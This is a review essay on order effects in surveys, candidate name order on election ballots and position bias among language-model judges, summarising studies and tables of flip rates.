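The Gallup experiments can't settle this, since Holbrook and colleagues did not measure what respondents knew about each issue. Their difficulty score measures a question's wording, not how familiar its subject was. They point out that scores on the General Social Survey's vocabulary test are strongly related to education (a correlation of 0.47) but hardly related to age. Verbal skill is therefore probably part of the explanation for their education results, but knowledge may be too. Gallup's questions were mostly about subjects that were prominent in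 the news, which may be one reason the average shift was so small.

Some older findings count against the idea that a firm connection with an issue protects people from order effects. Höhne and Lenzner (2015), in *Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking*, cite work by George Bishop finding that order effects were largely unrelated to how involved respondents were with an issue. Knäuper and colleagues likewise note that researchers have repeatedly failed to show that people with settled attitudes are less open to this general kind of influence. But caring about an issue is different from knowing about it. A proper test of McClendon's argument would measure schooling and knowledge separately for the same people, and ask them about both familiar and obscure issues.

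The card of children's qualities shows that ignorance of the subject can't be the whole explanation. Everyone knows what honesty and good manners are, but many respondents probably lacked a reason to put one good quality ahead of another. This is a low-information choice, one in which the chooser has little basis for preferring one option to another. Such choices can arise when the subject is unfamiliar or when all the options seem good.

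### What people look at

Cards and telephone polls show only people's answers, so for a long time researchers could only infer that early options get more attention. Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2008), in *Eye-Tracking Data*, recorded people's eye movements while they filled in a web survey. People looked longer at the first few options in a list than at the last few, and they tended to choose the early ones. Kaminska and Foulsham (2014), in *Real-world Eye-tracking in Face-to-face and Web Modes*, give some of the details. About 10% of respondents never looked at the last two options in a list of 12, and 75% to 80% skipped at least one option on the questions studied.

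But skipping can't explain a very large order effect. If 10% of people never see an option, it should lose about a tenth of its support. Good manners lost three-fifths of its support when it moved from the top of the card to the bottom. Unless people skip far more on a card than on a screen, most of those who didn't choose manners at the bottom must have seen it and given it less thought, or had already chosen three qualities they were content with.

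Höhne and Lenzner tracked eye movements on rating scales that ran from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", or the reverse. They obtained usable recordings from 75 of the 84 people they recruited. When the six answers were in a vertical list, people looked at the top half more often than the bottom half, whichever end of the scale was on top. With "disagree strongly" at the top, they looked at the top three answers 3.0 times on average and the bottom three 1.5 times. When the answers were in a horizontal row, people looked mostly at the middle, and there was little difference between the halves.

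The answers themselves did not change significantly. Höhne and Lenzner calculate that they would have needed about 250 people per group to detect a difference of the size they observed on the vertical scales, but they had just over 40 per group. They also found that people who looked longer at the first half of a scale were more likely to choose an answer from it. They take this as support for satisficing theory, but choosing an answer could also have caused the longer looking, since a person who has decided on an answer has to look at it to click on it.

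### Rating scales and short lists

Larger experiments confirm that order can affect answers on rating scales. *Effects of Stem and Response Order on Response Patterns in Satisfaction Ratings*, by Smyth, Israel and colleagues (2019), used four web and mail surveys with between 1,143 and 1,983 respondents each. They asked eight questions about satisfaction, for example with living in Nebraska. Some respondents saw "very satisfied" as the first answer option and others saw "very dissatisfied" first. The experiment also varied whether "satisfied" or "dissatisfied" came first in the question itself.

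Answer order significantly affected responses to all eight questions. On four of them, people were somewhat more likely to choose "satisfied" over "very satisfied" when the scale began at the negative end. Satisficing theory predicts this, because a satisfied person who reads down from "very dissatisfied" reaches "satisfied" first.

A model fitted to a survey of people who had taken a Florida nature course implies that about 0.1% would choose "very dissatisfied" when it was listed last and about 4% when it was listed first. Nearly everyone else was satisfied, so it is unlikely that many of the 4% had searched their memories and settled on an acceptable answer. Smyth and colleagues offer a more likely explanation, that people expect the best answer to be at the top. Some probably ticked the first box without noticing that the scale ran from worst to best.

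A mistake like this can produce the same totals as satisficing, but it can happen only when the options have a natural order. It couldn't happen with a choice between unemployment and crime.

Other studies of rating scales have mostly found small effects or none. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* lists ten earlier experiments. In nine of them, reversing the scale moved the average answer by 0.04 to 0.18 standard deviations, and in the tenth by 0.66. *Effects of response order on Likert-type scales* (2000) found no substantial effect among 858 college and junior high school students, and suggests that motivated participants and clear questions keep such effects small.

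A small effect can still matter when organisations list the same scale's answers in different orders. *Testing the Impact of Variations in Administration* notes that the answer options in the K10, a widely used measure of psychological distress, originally began with "all of the time". The Australian Bureau of Statistics begins with "none of the time". If some people favour the first answers they read, the Australian version will make the population look less distressed than the original would.

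In *Effect Of Response Position And Number Of Responses On Response Selection*, Eveland and Sekely asked 232 supermarket buyers which of four trade magazines they read regularly, and rotated the order of the magazines. On average, 66.8% said they read a magazine when it came first and 62.1% when it came last. They found no significant effect and concluded that researchers need not worry about order in lists of four or fewer. But only about 60 people saw each version of the list, so the experiment could easily have missed a shift of a few points. Holbrook and colleagues found shifts of that size in questions with only two options, although those questions were spoken.

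### What the totals leave out about individuals

Split-ballot experiments can set a minimum on how many people responded to order. Respondents chose good manners 16.3 percentage points more often when it was at the top of the card than when it was at the bottom. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 16.3% of people would choose it from the top but not from the bottom. That is at least three in five of those who chose it from the top, though the data don't show which individuals they were.

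For the average Gallup question, the same reasoning shows only that order decided the answers of at least 2% of respondents. The true figure could be much higher if order influenced people in opposite directions. Holbrook and colleagues raise this possibility for the questions whose first sentence sounded complete. Those questions may have led some people to concentrate on the first option and others on the second, so that the two effects cancelled out, or they may have made people think more carefully.

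The same doubt applies to the small shift among people with some college education. Satisficing theory implies that order affected few of them, but the Gallup data are also consistent with order affecting many of them in opposite directions.

Eye-tracking can show that a particular person never looked at the last option. But each participant in Höhne and Lenzner's experiment saw each scale in only one direction, so the experiment couldn't show what that person would have answered if the option had come first.

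## Candidate order on election ballots

Some places vary the order of candidates' names between voting districts or draw it by lot. Their election returns amount to large experiments on order effects, with people making real decisions. Voters made many of those decisions with little information, because people who come to vote for president find dozens of other races on the same ballot. In 1992, voters in Cleveland, Ohio, faced more than 40 county and statewide races, including those for sheriff, county treasurer and many judges.

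### The low-information explanation

Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, explain why order might matter in such races. Some people who know nothing about the candidates skip the race, but others feel that a good citizen should vote in every race. If the ballot lists the candidates' parties, these voters can choose by party. If they recognise a name, they may assume it is the incumbent's and consider that candidate the safer choice.

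Without such cues, voters should mostly favour early names, for the same reasons that survey respondents favour early options when reading them on a card. The last name should benefit only if voters can think of nothing but reasons against the candidates.

Miller and Krosnick expected the effects to be largest when the ballot doesn't list the candidates' parties, newspapers have ignored the race and no incumbent is running. They also expected larger effects towards the end of a long ballot, where voters may be tired and the offices seem less important.

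### Rotation and lotteries

First-listed candidates can win for reasons other than their position, so counting their wins isn't enough to measure an order effect. On an alphabetical ballot, a candidate called Adams is listed early but also has an early initial, which may itself attract votes. People tend to like their own initials, and surnames from the first half of the alphabet are more common. In the Columbus, Ohio, telephone book, those surnames filled 655 pages, against 374 for the second half. Massachusetts lists incumbents first, according to Ballotpedia's *Rules on ballot order and party labeling*, but incumbents would often win from any position.

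Rotating the order of names makes it possible to separate the effect of a candidate's position from the effect of their name. Ohio officials listed the precincts and ordered the first one's ballot alphabetically. For each following precinct, they moved the top name to the bottom, so that every candidate was first in an equal share of precincts. If the groups of precincts with different ballot orders are otherwise alike, a candidate's vote share should differ between them only because of order. Miller and Krosnick compared the groups on turnout and number of voters and found 2 significant differences in 159 tests, fewer than the 8 or so that chance alone could have produced.

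Before each California election, officials randomly draw the 26 letters from a container and use the resulting alphabet to order the candidates' names. In statewide races, they then rotate the names through the state's 80 Assembly districts. Most city and school board races keep a single order throughout, so researchers have to compare the first-listed candidates in many races with the other candidates. This works because the draw gives strong and weak candidates the same chance of being listed first.

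### Gains from first place in Ohio and California

Miller and Krosnick analysed 118 races from the 1992 elections in Ohio's three largest counties. Order had a significant effect in 57 of them (48%), and 89% of the significant effects were primacy effects. In two-candidate races with significant primacy, candidates received an average of 2.74 percentage points more when they were listed first, an order shift d of −2.74. The average shift in Gallup's telephone polls was 2.19 points in the opposite direction, as satisficing theory predicts when options are spoken rather than printed. The two averages are close in size, but Gallup's includes all the experiments, while Ohio's covers only races with significant primacy, so the typical shift in Ohio was smaller than 2.74 points.

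Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, studied 473 candidates in 80 statewide California races between 1978 and 2002. They compared each candidate's vote share when listed first with their average share when listed in any other position. The table gives the gains in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. For party primaries, vote share means share of the party's own vote.

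| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 (0.46) | 1.89 (0.32) |
| Republicans | −0.06 (0.53) | 2.16 (0.46) |
| Six minor parties | 0.16 to 0.56 | 0.40 to 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 (0.30) | 3.44 (0.78) |

In general elections, minor parties gain little in percentage points from being listed first, but the gain can be large relative to their support. In the 2000 presidential election, John Hagelin received about 0.1% of California's vote and gained 0.06 percentage points from being first.

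Judging by the standard errors, Democrats and Republicans in general elections are unlikely to gain much more than one point on average from being listed first, but a gain of half a point is possible. *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect*, which covers 402 candidates in 76 statewide California races, reports a small primacy effect regardless of the method of analysis.

An earlier result for George W. Bush shows how rotation can produce misleading results. Krosnick, Miller and Michael Tichy found that in 2000 Bush did about 9.5 points better in the California districts that listed him first than in those that listed him last. Ho and Imai found almost the same pattern in the share of registered Republicans, which ballot order could not have affected. Because there were seven candidates, Bush was listed first in only 11 or 12 of the 80 districts, and a single draw had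 determined which ones. When Ho and Imai compared first position with all other positions, his gain fell to about one point, which chance could easily explain.

Order may still have affected Bush's vote. According to Ohio State University's *New research shows candidate name order will matter in California recall election*, Bush also received more votes in North Dakota and Ohio when he was listed first.

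### A sceptical analysis

Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen (2005), in *How Much is Enough?*, doubt that being listed first on the ballot brings a consistent advantage. They studied eight statewide races in California's 1998 general election, comparing the first and last ballot positions with those in between. Their model adjusted for each census tract's party registration, ideology and share of Hispanic and female voters. Candidates gained significantly from being listed first no more often than from being listed last, and significant losses were more common than gains.

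In the race for lieutenant governor, the Democrat gained 2.6 points from being first and 2.2 from being last, while the Libertarian lost slightly from both. It is hard to see why being at either end of the ballot would help one candidate and hurt another. Differences between districts may be the cause, as in Bush's case, because each candidate was first in only 11 or 12 districts and last in about as many. The adjustments should reduce this problem but may not remove it. Using census tracts doesn't help much, since all the tracts in a district had the same order.

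Ho and Imai's data include these 1998 races and many others, with a separate draw for each election, so their averages are better evidence about the usual effect. The analysis by Alvarez and colleagues is more useful as evidence against the assumption that every candidate gains from being listed first. That assumption mattered in a court case over the 2001 mayoral election in Compton, California. A trial judge reassigned some of the winner's votes to the losing mayor because of the ballot order, but an appeal court later reversed the decision. Alvarez and Hasen disclose that they worked for the city as experts in the case.

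### Local elections

*Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) uses the largest recent set of randomised ballots, from 29,076 nonpartisan local elections in California between 1995 and 2021. First-listed candidates received 33% of the vote on average and the others 22.9%. Most of this difference comes from variation in the number of candidates per race, not from ballot order. Every race has one first-listed candidate, but a two-candidate race has only one other candidate and a nine-candidate race has eight. The others therefore come disproportionately from crowded races, where the vote is split more ways.

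After adjusting for the number of candidates, Freeder and colleagues estimated that being listed first raised a candidate's vote share by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. This small gain made first-listed candidates about 5 percentage points more likely to win.

### Does information make the effect smaller?

The evidence on party labels fits the low-information explanation best. In Ohio, the difference between first and last place was 1.34 points smaller in races with party labels, after adjusting for press coverage, incumbency and place on the ballot. In California, Democrats and Republicans gained about 2 points from first place in primaries, where all candidates for a nomination belong to the same party, but nothing measurable in general elections. Koppell and Steen, in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, also found an advantage in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary,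 where candidates did better in first place than in any other position in 71 of 79 contests.

Primaries also differ from general elections in their voters and number of candidates, so this comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect. Miller and Krosnick describe a 1974 mock election that comes closer to doing so. People who knew nothing about the two candidates strongly favoured the one listed first. This preference weakened considerably when the researchers told people the candidates' parties and poll standings.

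Publicity also seems to reduce the order effect. Miller and Krosnick counted how often the main local newspapers mentioned the candidates in the two months before the election. The order effect was 1.56 points smaller in the most covered race than in the least covered one. It was also larger in races that many voters skipped, and skipping a race suggests that voters knew little about it. Freeder and colleagues found larger effects for offices such as treasurer, clerk and school board member than for mayor, where the effect was not significant. In Texas primaries, according to Democracy Docket's *How Ballot Design Impacts Election Results*, order made a difference of one or two points in high-profile races and up to about 10 in others.

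The evidence on voters' own knowledge is more limited. Across five races on the ballot in all three Ohio counties, the average effect was 3.65 points in Franklin County, 1.66 in Hamilton and 1.08 in Cuyahoga. In exit polls from the regions around them, 52%, 65% and 71% of voters, respectively, had some college education. The effect was larger where fewer voters had some college education, but with only three counties, that ranking would occur by chance one time in six. Franklin also used different voting equipment from the other two.

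The evidence on incumbency fits less well. The Ohio effect was 0.32 points smaller when an incumbent was running, but this difference was not significant by the usual standard. In *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, Meredith and Salant (2012) studied 7,846 California city council, school board and community college races, many of which are probably also in Freeder and colleagues' data. The advantage of being listed first was about the same whether or not all the incumbents were running again. Being listed first also raised incumbents' chances of winning by 2 points more than other candidates', even though the ballot identified the incumbents.

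Part of the reason may be that a few extra votes change the result only for candidates who are close to winning, as incumbents often are. But stronger candidates also gained more votes. Meredith and Salant ranked the candidates in each ballot position by vote share and compared those at the same rank. Being listed first added 2.9 points at the 90th percentile and 1.9 points at the 10th. If uninformed voters simply ticked the first name, weak and strong candidates should gain equally. Some of the voters who favour the first candidate must therefore know something about that candidate, or learn it from the ballot.

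Meredith and Salant found evidence against the explanation that first-listed candidates have an advantage because voters choose the first acceptable name. They studied races for two or three seats, in which voters can choose as many candidates as there are seats. A voter working down the list would still have a vote left at the second name, so being listed second should be as good as being listed first. But first-listed candidates won 6.9 percentage points more often than second-listed ones. Some voters may not have known that they could choose more than one candidate. In one school board race for three seats, a quarter of those who voted chose only one, though some may have done so for tactical reasons. The result also leaves open the weaker possibility that voters consider several names but give the first one more thought.

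### Ambivalence, haste and guesses about party

A choice can also be low-information when a voter knows a good deal about both candidates but still cannot choose between them. A party label could decide the vote for this ambivalent voter or for one who knows little about the candidates. More press coverage should help the uninformed voter more reliably, because it may give the ambivalent voter more reasons to support each candidate.

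*Moderators of Candidate Name‐Order Effects in Elections* reports an experiment in a national internet survey in which participants read about the positions of two hypothetical candidates and voted for one. Being listed first helped a candidate more when participants had less information and when they felt more ambivalent. It also helped more among people with weaker cognitive skills and people who put less effort into evaluating the candidates.

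Real ballots provide little evidence that haste produces an order effect, although the last finding suggests that it could, even when information is available. If voters hurried or tired, order should matter more towards the end of the ballot, but in Ohio the effect was 1.79 points smaller in the last races on the ballot than in the first. Miller and Krosnick suggest that tired voters may have started choosing at random, which would reduce the effect. Freeder and colleagues found a gain of 1.5 points in local races held alongside presidential elections, when ballots are long, and 1.1 points in races held separately from national elections. That difference was not statistically significant, and it could also reflect less informed voters turning out for the presidential race.

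Being listed first doesn't always help a candidate, even when voters have no information about the choices. *Order effects of ballot position without information-induced confirmatory bias* reports a mock election in which 720 people chose among six fictitious parties with meaningless names, and each party appeared equally often in every position. Parties received fewer votes when they were at either end of the list.

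Voters may also treat the order as information. *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes* (Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) studies judicial elections in North Carolina, where some races showed the candidates' parties and others did not. Voters could learn from the labelled races which party came first and assume the same order in the unlabelled ones. When the order was different, some voted for the wrong party's candidate. The researchers estimate that this happened with about 13% of votes in the affected races between 2004 and 2016, according to Carolina Journal's *Study*. These voters lacked information about the candidates, but they were using the order to find their own party's candidate rather than settling for the first name.

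### What election returns cannot show

Ballots are secret, and each voter sees a race in only one order, whereas a model judge in a swap test sees both orders. Election returns, like split-ballot experiments, therefore measure only the net effect of order.

Election returns also don't show which voters chose a candidate because of the ballot order. Survey researchers can compare respondents by schooling or age, but election researchers have to compare races, counties and precincts. A larger effect in obscure races is consistent with uninformed voters choosing the first name, but it doesn't show that those voters knew less than others who voted in the same race. The internet experiment allowed that comparison between individuals, but its candidates were hypothetical and its participants had nothing at stake.

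## Swapping the answers shown to model judges

A swap test, unlike an election, shows which individual verdicts depend on order. In an early test in 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. They then asked three model judges to compare each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
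|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1, assistants renamed | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% |

With the standard prompt, all three judges favoured the first answer. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart. When the two answers were identical, the judges rated them a tie. Some rows fall short of 100% because a few outputs had the wrong format.

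The last row shows a test of whether the judges were responding to an answer's position or its name. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1 went from favouring the first answer to favouring the second. They concluded that it favoured the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's results barely changed. Alphabetical ballots pose a similar problem, since a candidate called Adams has both an early position and an early initial. Many later swap tests call the first answer A in both orders, so they can't separate a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter.

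### Twenty-one judges in 2026

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, which come with experts' votes, and 350 from JudgeBench, a harder set that includes mathematics and coding problems and labels answers as correct or incorrect. They measured position-bias scores only on MT-Bench, where the scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Among the judges given both swap tests, the median flip rate was about 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.

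| Judge | Position-bias score, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Agreement with JudgeBench's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |
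| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 86.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |

The median of 9% is lower than the flip rates of 25% to 50% that Norman and colleagues cite from earlier studies. This suggests progress, but some of the difference may come from the pairs being compared. MT-Bench includes many comparisons between models of very different ability, which are easier to judge than two answers from the same model. Newer judges did not always do better on the same pairs. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 0.083, which was worse than the 0.045 scored by GPT-4o, from May 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came out within a month of each other and scored 0.002 and 0.125.

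Most judges flipped more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M2.7 flipped slightly less often, while the flip rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about two-fifths. These last two decreases could be due to chance, since a flip rate of 2% on 350 pairs is only seven or eight flips. But neither judge had the sharp increase that most of the others did.

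The last column of the table suggests why. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with JudgeBench's labels about 96% of the time, so the benchmark was not hard for them. A judge that can work out which solution is correct has a strong reason to choose it in either order. Many MT-Bench questions ask for writing such as a travel blog post, and even a very capable judge may find two answers about equally good.

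Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning in most cases, to keep the judges comparable and to stop long reasoning from using up the space for the verdict. They limited Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning, less than a paragraph. The results therefore describe judges that answer almost immediately.

They had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, all of which can reason at length, would score below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. In this test, it could reason a little, while the other two could not reason at all. One model's result is too little to show that reasoning helps, but the failed prediction doesn't show that reasoning is useless, because the two models that missed the threshold weren't using it.

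### Why a repeatable verdict can still depend on order

Norman and colleagues ran every judge at a temperature of 0, so the same prompt nearly always produced the same verdict. But swapping the answers changes the prompt, so Qwen 3 8B could almost always give the same verdict when a prompt was repeated and still have the worst position-bias score.

Qwen 3 8B's retest reliability of 0.992 makes it possible to work out how many of its flips could be due to chance. Norman and colleagues measure reliability with Krippendorff's α, defined as

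α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>,

where D<sub>o</sub> is how often repeated runs disagree and D<sub>e</sub> is how often they would disagree if the verdicts had nothing to do with the pairs. With three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie), D<sub>e</sub> is at most two-thirds. Two runs in the same order therefore disagree on at most (1 − α) × 2/3 of the pairs. For Qwen 3 8B, that is about 0.5%. Its verdict changed on 18.9% of pairs when the answers swapped places, so order must be responsible for nearly all of those flips.

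The same calculation gives a different result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has a reliability of 0.946. Randomness could change up to 3.6% of its verdicts, and its flip rate was 4.1%, so it may have had almost no order effect on MT-Bench. MiniMax M2.7 falls in between, since randomness could explain at most 7.5 points of its 18.1% flip rate. Its low score of 0.020 suggests that many of the remaining flips went in opposite directions and cancelled out.

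For Qwen 3 8B, the flip rate is better evidence of an order effect than the score, because ties may have inflated the score. Without ties, a score can't be more than half the flip rate, but nine of the 17 judges with both figures, including Qwen 3 8B, have scores above that limit. The scores and the ranking based on them are therefore only a rough guide.

*MEDit-Bench* (Ogata, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger order effect when a model judged videos. Professional editors cut videos of 7 to 18 minutes to between one and three minutes to convey a message such as "The revenge of the white rabbit". Gemini-3-pro chose cuts from the same videos for the same messages. A Gemini judge then watched a human edit and a Gemini edit and decided which conveyed the message better.

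The human edit won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. The difference d, the share in last place minus the share in first place, is therefore 20.2 − 55.6 = −35.4 points. This is a primacy effect, equivalent to a position-bias score of 0.177. The flip rate can't be smaller than the absolute value of d, so it is at least 35.4%. Repeated runs in the same order agreed on 83% to 87% of pairs, so randomness changed about 13% to 17% of verdicts.

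In this case, the order determined which editor seemed better. Ogata and colleagues also asked people to compare the edits, and these evaluators preferred the human edits 56.7% of the time. The judge preferred the human edits only 37.9% of the time averaged over both orders, but 55.6% of the time when they came first. The second figure is close to the evaluators' because a position bias happened to offset the judge's preference for Gemini's edits. Someone who tested only that order might have concluded that the judge shared people's taste. Even in that order, the judge and the evaluators agreed on only 59.9% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

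Even without repeated runs, we can tell that some flip rates are too high for randomness alone to explain. If a judge ignores order and chooses X with probability *p* each time, two independent runs will give different winners with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to four families of older open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The judges compared answers in both orders and named different winners on 55.4% of the pairs, and Gemma 2 did so on 78.8%.

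These judges chose the first answer in 77.8% of their verdicts. Ignoring ties, they chose it about 56 percentage points more often than the second. That gap is almost equal to the flip rate, so nearly every flip must have favoured the first answer. Awuni and colleagues mostly ran compressed versions of the models, and the answers came from the same four families. The compression or the small quality gaps between the answers may help explain why these judges flipped so much more often than those of Norman and colleagues.

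### Do judges favour the first answer or the second?

The judges tested by Zheng, Ogata, Awuni and their colleagues mostly favoured the first answer, but other judges favour the second. GPT-4o-mini seems to have favoured the first in one study and the second in another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that answer A won most of the trials on 21 of 29 questions, and interprets this as a preference for the first answer. In *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of summaries in both orders. It chose whichever summary came second on 273 pairs, and whichever came first on 27.

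The first of these results is doubtful because *The Coin Flip Judge?* describes answer "A" in two inconsistent ways. It gave each pair to the judge 50 times in random order and describes "A" as the answer shown first. But it also describes A as GPT-4o-mini's answer and B as GPT-4o's, and it warns that GPT-4o-mini may have preferred its own writing. If the order was random, that preference could not have given the first answer extra wins, because GPT-4o-mini's answer would have been shown first only about half the time.

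The letter "A" probably meant a particular answer rather than the first place, because the verdicts were so stable. On half of the questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in at least 96% of trials. If "A" meant the first place, the judge would have chosen the same place almost every time, whichever answer was in it. That is hard to believe of a model that flipped on only 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs. If "A" meant a particular answer, the 21 wins may show only that GPT-4o-mini favored its own answers. The order may also not have been random, in which case the two explanations can't be separated.

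So GPT-4o-mini's preference for the second summary is well supported, but its preference for the first answer elsewhere is not. Norman and colleagues' results can't confirm or rule out that preference, because their score doesn't show which position a judge favors.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also behaved very differently in two tests. On MT-Bench it had a score of 0.041 and a flip rate of 12.3%. On summaries, 794 of its 795 flips favoured the answer shown second. *BayesJudge* uses 1,000 pairs in another analysis of the same collection, and if the swap test covered the same pairs, Haiku chose whichever answer came second on about 79% of them. A difference in how the two studies measure bias can't explain the gap, because a flip rate of 12.3% limits the net lean on MT-Bench to at most about 12 points. Haiku may still have leaned towards the second answer in both tests, but much more strongly on summaries.

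*BayesJudge* expresses each judge's lean towards the first answer as a number, β, which is negative if the judge leans towards the second. Let θ be how strongly the judge prefers X to Y, setting aside their order. The log-odds that it chooses X over Y are then 2(θ + β) when X comes first and 2(θ − β) when X comes second. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 4β, so β can be calculated from the two orders together, but a single order can't separate it from θ.

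For two equally good summaries, θ is zero and the odds of choosing the second over the first are e<sup>−2β</sup> to 1:

| Judge | Chose second in both orders | Chose first in both orders | Estimated β | Odds of choosing the second of two equal summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 794 | 1 | −2.35 | about 110 to 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 273 | 27 | −0.57 | about 3 to 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68 | 38 | −0.11 | about 1.2 to 1 |

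The model behind these odds assumes that a judge's lean is equally strong for every pair, which may not be true. DeepSeek-V4-Flash probably has a small preference for the second summary too, because a split of 68 to 38 would be unlikely if it had no lean (p is about 0.005 in a simple sign test). *BayesJudge* describes it as effectively unaffected by position because the range of plausible values for its β includes zero.

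### Task, prompt or model?

The task could explain why Haiku's lean was so much stronger on summaries. If two summaries of the same article are often close in quality, a fixed preference for the second position will decide more of the verdicts, even though the preference is no stronger. But closeness in quality can't turn a preference for the first position into one for the second.

The prompts also differed. *BayesJudge* told its judges to reply with a single letter (A or B, or C for a tie), so they could not write anything before the verdict. Norman and colleagues' judges gave some reasons with their verdicts. Having to explain a choice might weaken a judge's preference for one position, but neither study compared the two kinds of prompt on the same pairs.

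There is some evidence that the prompt's wording matters. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tried a second prompt with the same meaning but different phrasing and step-by-step instructions. The winning answer changed in 5 of 20 cases (two judges, ten questions each), but the study doesn't report whether these changes favoured one position. Zheng and colleagues' experiment with Claude-v1 is more direct evidence, because renaming the assistants was enough to reverse which position the model favoured. However, Claude-v1 dates from 2023, and the same change had little effect on GPT-4.

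Differences between models are easier to establish, because several studies gave different judges the same task. All three judges in *BayesJudge* had the same prompt and summaries, but their leans towards one position ranged from slight to overwhelming. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), judges compared two audio recordings on five criteria, and the direction of the lean also differed. Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the first recording on every criterion. SpeechJudge, a model trained mainly to assess how natural speech sounds, favoured the second, and its accuracy was 29.4 points higher when the correct recording came second.

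*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* likewise found that judges choosing from a list of rubric scores had order biases in different directions, but that each judge's bias kept the same direction across datasets. If the same is true of judges that compare two answers, the direction depends mainly on the model, and the task mostly affects how often the bias decides the verdict. This fits the evidence from Haiku but not the evidence from Claude-v1. It also fits the evidence from GPT-4o-mini if that model's supposed preference for the first answer was really a preference for its own writing.

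A better test would give the same judge two tasks, each with two prompts, and report the size and direction of the order shift. If the direction changed with the prompt but not with the task, the prompt's wording would be the cause. The test would also have to vary the answers' letter labels separately from their positions, so that the first answer was sometimes labeled B.

### Judges that reason before the verdict

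*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tests Qwen 3 4B, a small model, with reasoning on and off. The tests cover position bias and several other biases, such as a preference for answers that a majority supposedly likes. The model's average consistency was between 83% and 91% without reasoning, depending on the type of bias, and between 91% and 94% with it. Both ranges leave out the bias towards longer answers, which affected the model more. Reasoning seems to reduce the inconsistency but doesn't remove it.

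Larger and newer models also show order effects when they reason. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) asked them which of two machine-learning experiments had the sounder design. A language model had created each of the 1,858 pairs by summarising an experiment from a published paper as a proposal, then making a copy with one flaw, such as an unfair comparison or a measure that doesn't match the claim. The proposals are about 1,050 words long, and the change typically affects 2% of the text.

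Claude Opus 5 chose the original design in both orders on 77.9% of pairs. Claude Fable 5 did so on 79.6% of the pairs it answered, but it declined to answer some. Opus 4.6 did so on about 43% of pairs, although it chose the original about 66% of the time when each order was counted separately.

These two figures give the flip rate, which is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in only one order. Each such pair adds half a point to the second figure and nothing to the first, so the flip rate is twice the difference between them. For Opus 4.6, that is about 2 × (66 − 43) = 46%. The model was wrong in both orders on only about 11% of pairs, so most of its failures depended on the order. For Opus 5, the same calculation gives roughly 16% to 20%.

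With its reasoning off, Opus 4.6 had flipped on only 3.8% of pairs in MT-Bench and 2.2% in JudgeBench. The tasks are too different for this comparison to show that reasoning made it less consistent. Ebadian and colleagues also removed pairs that some models had solved in both orders, so flips are more common in the remaining set than in the original collection. They also estimate from human checks that about 14% of the pairs are not valid. But the comparison does show that a low flip rate on one set of questions does not guarantee a low rate on another.

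When a judge was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the sound design first, so the judges leaned towards the first design. To check whether these correct answers were just lucky picks, Ebadian and colleagues had another model, Opus 4.7, read the judges' explanations for them. Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw in 92.0% of these cases, and Haiku 4.5 in 75.7%.

Ebadian and colleagues conclude that most of these successes were not lucky guesses. They suggest that reading the flawed design first may distort how the judge sees the sound one. But the judge's explanations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two designs are almost identical. A judge that had already chosen the first design and had to justify that choice would find little to criticise in the second except the planted flaw.

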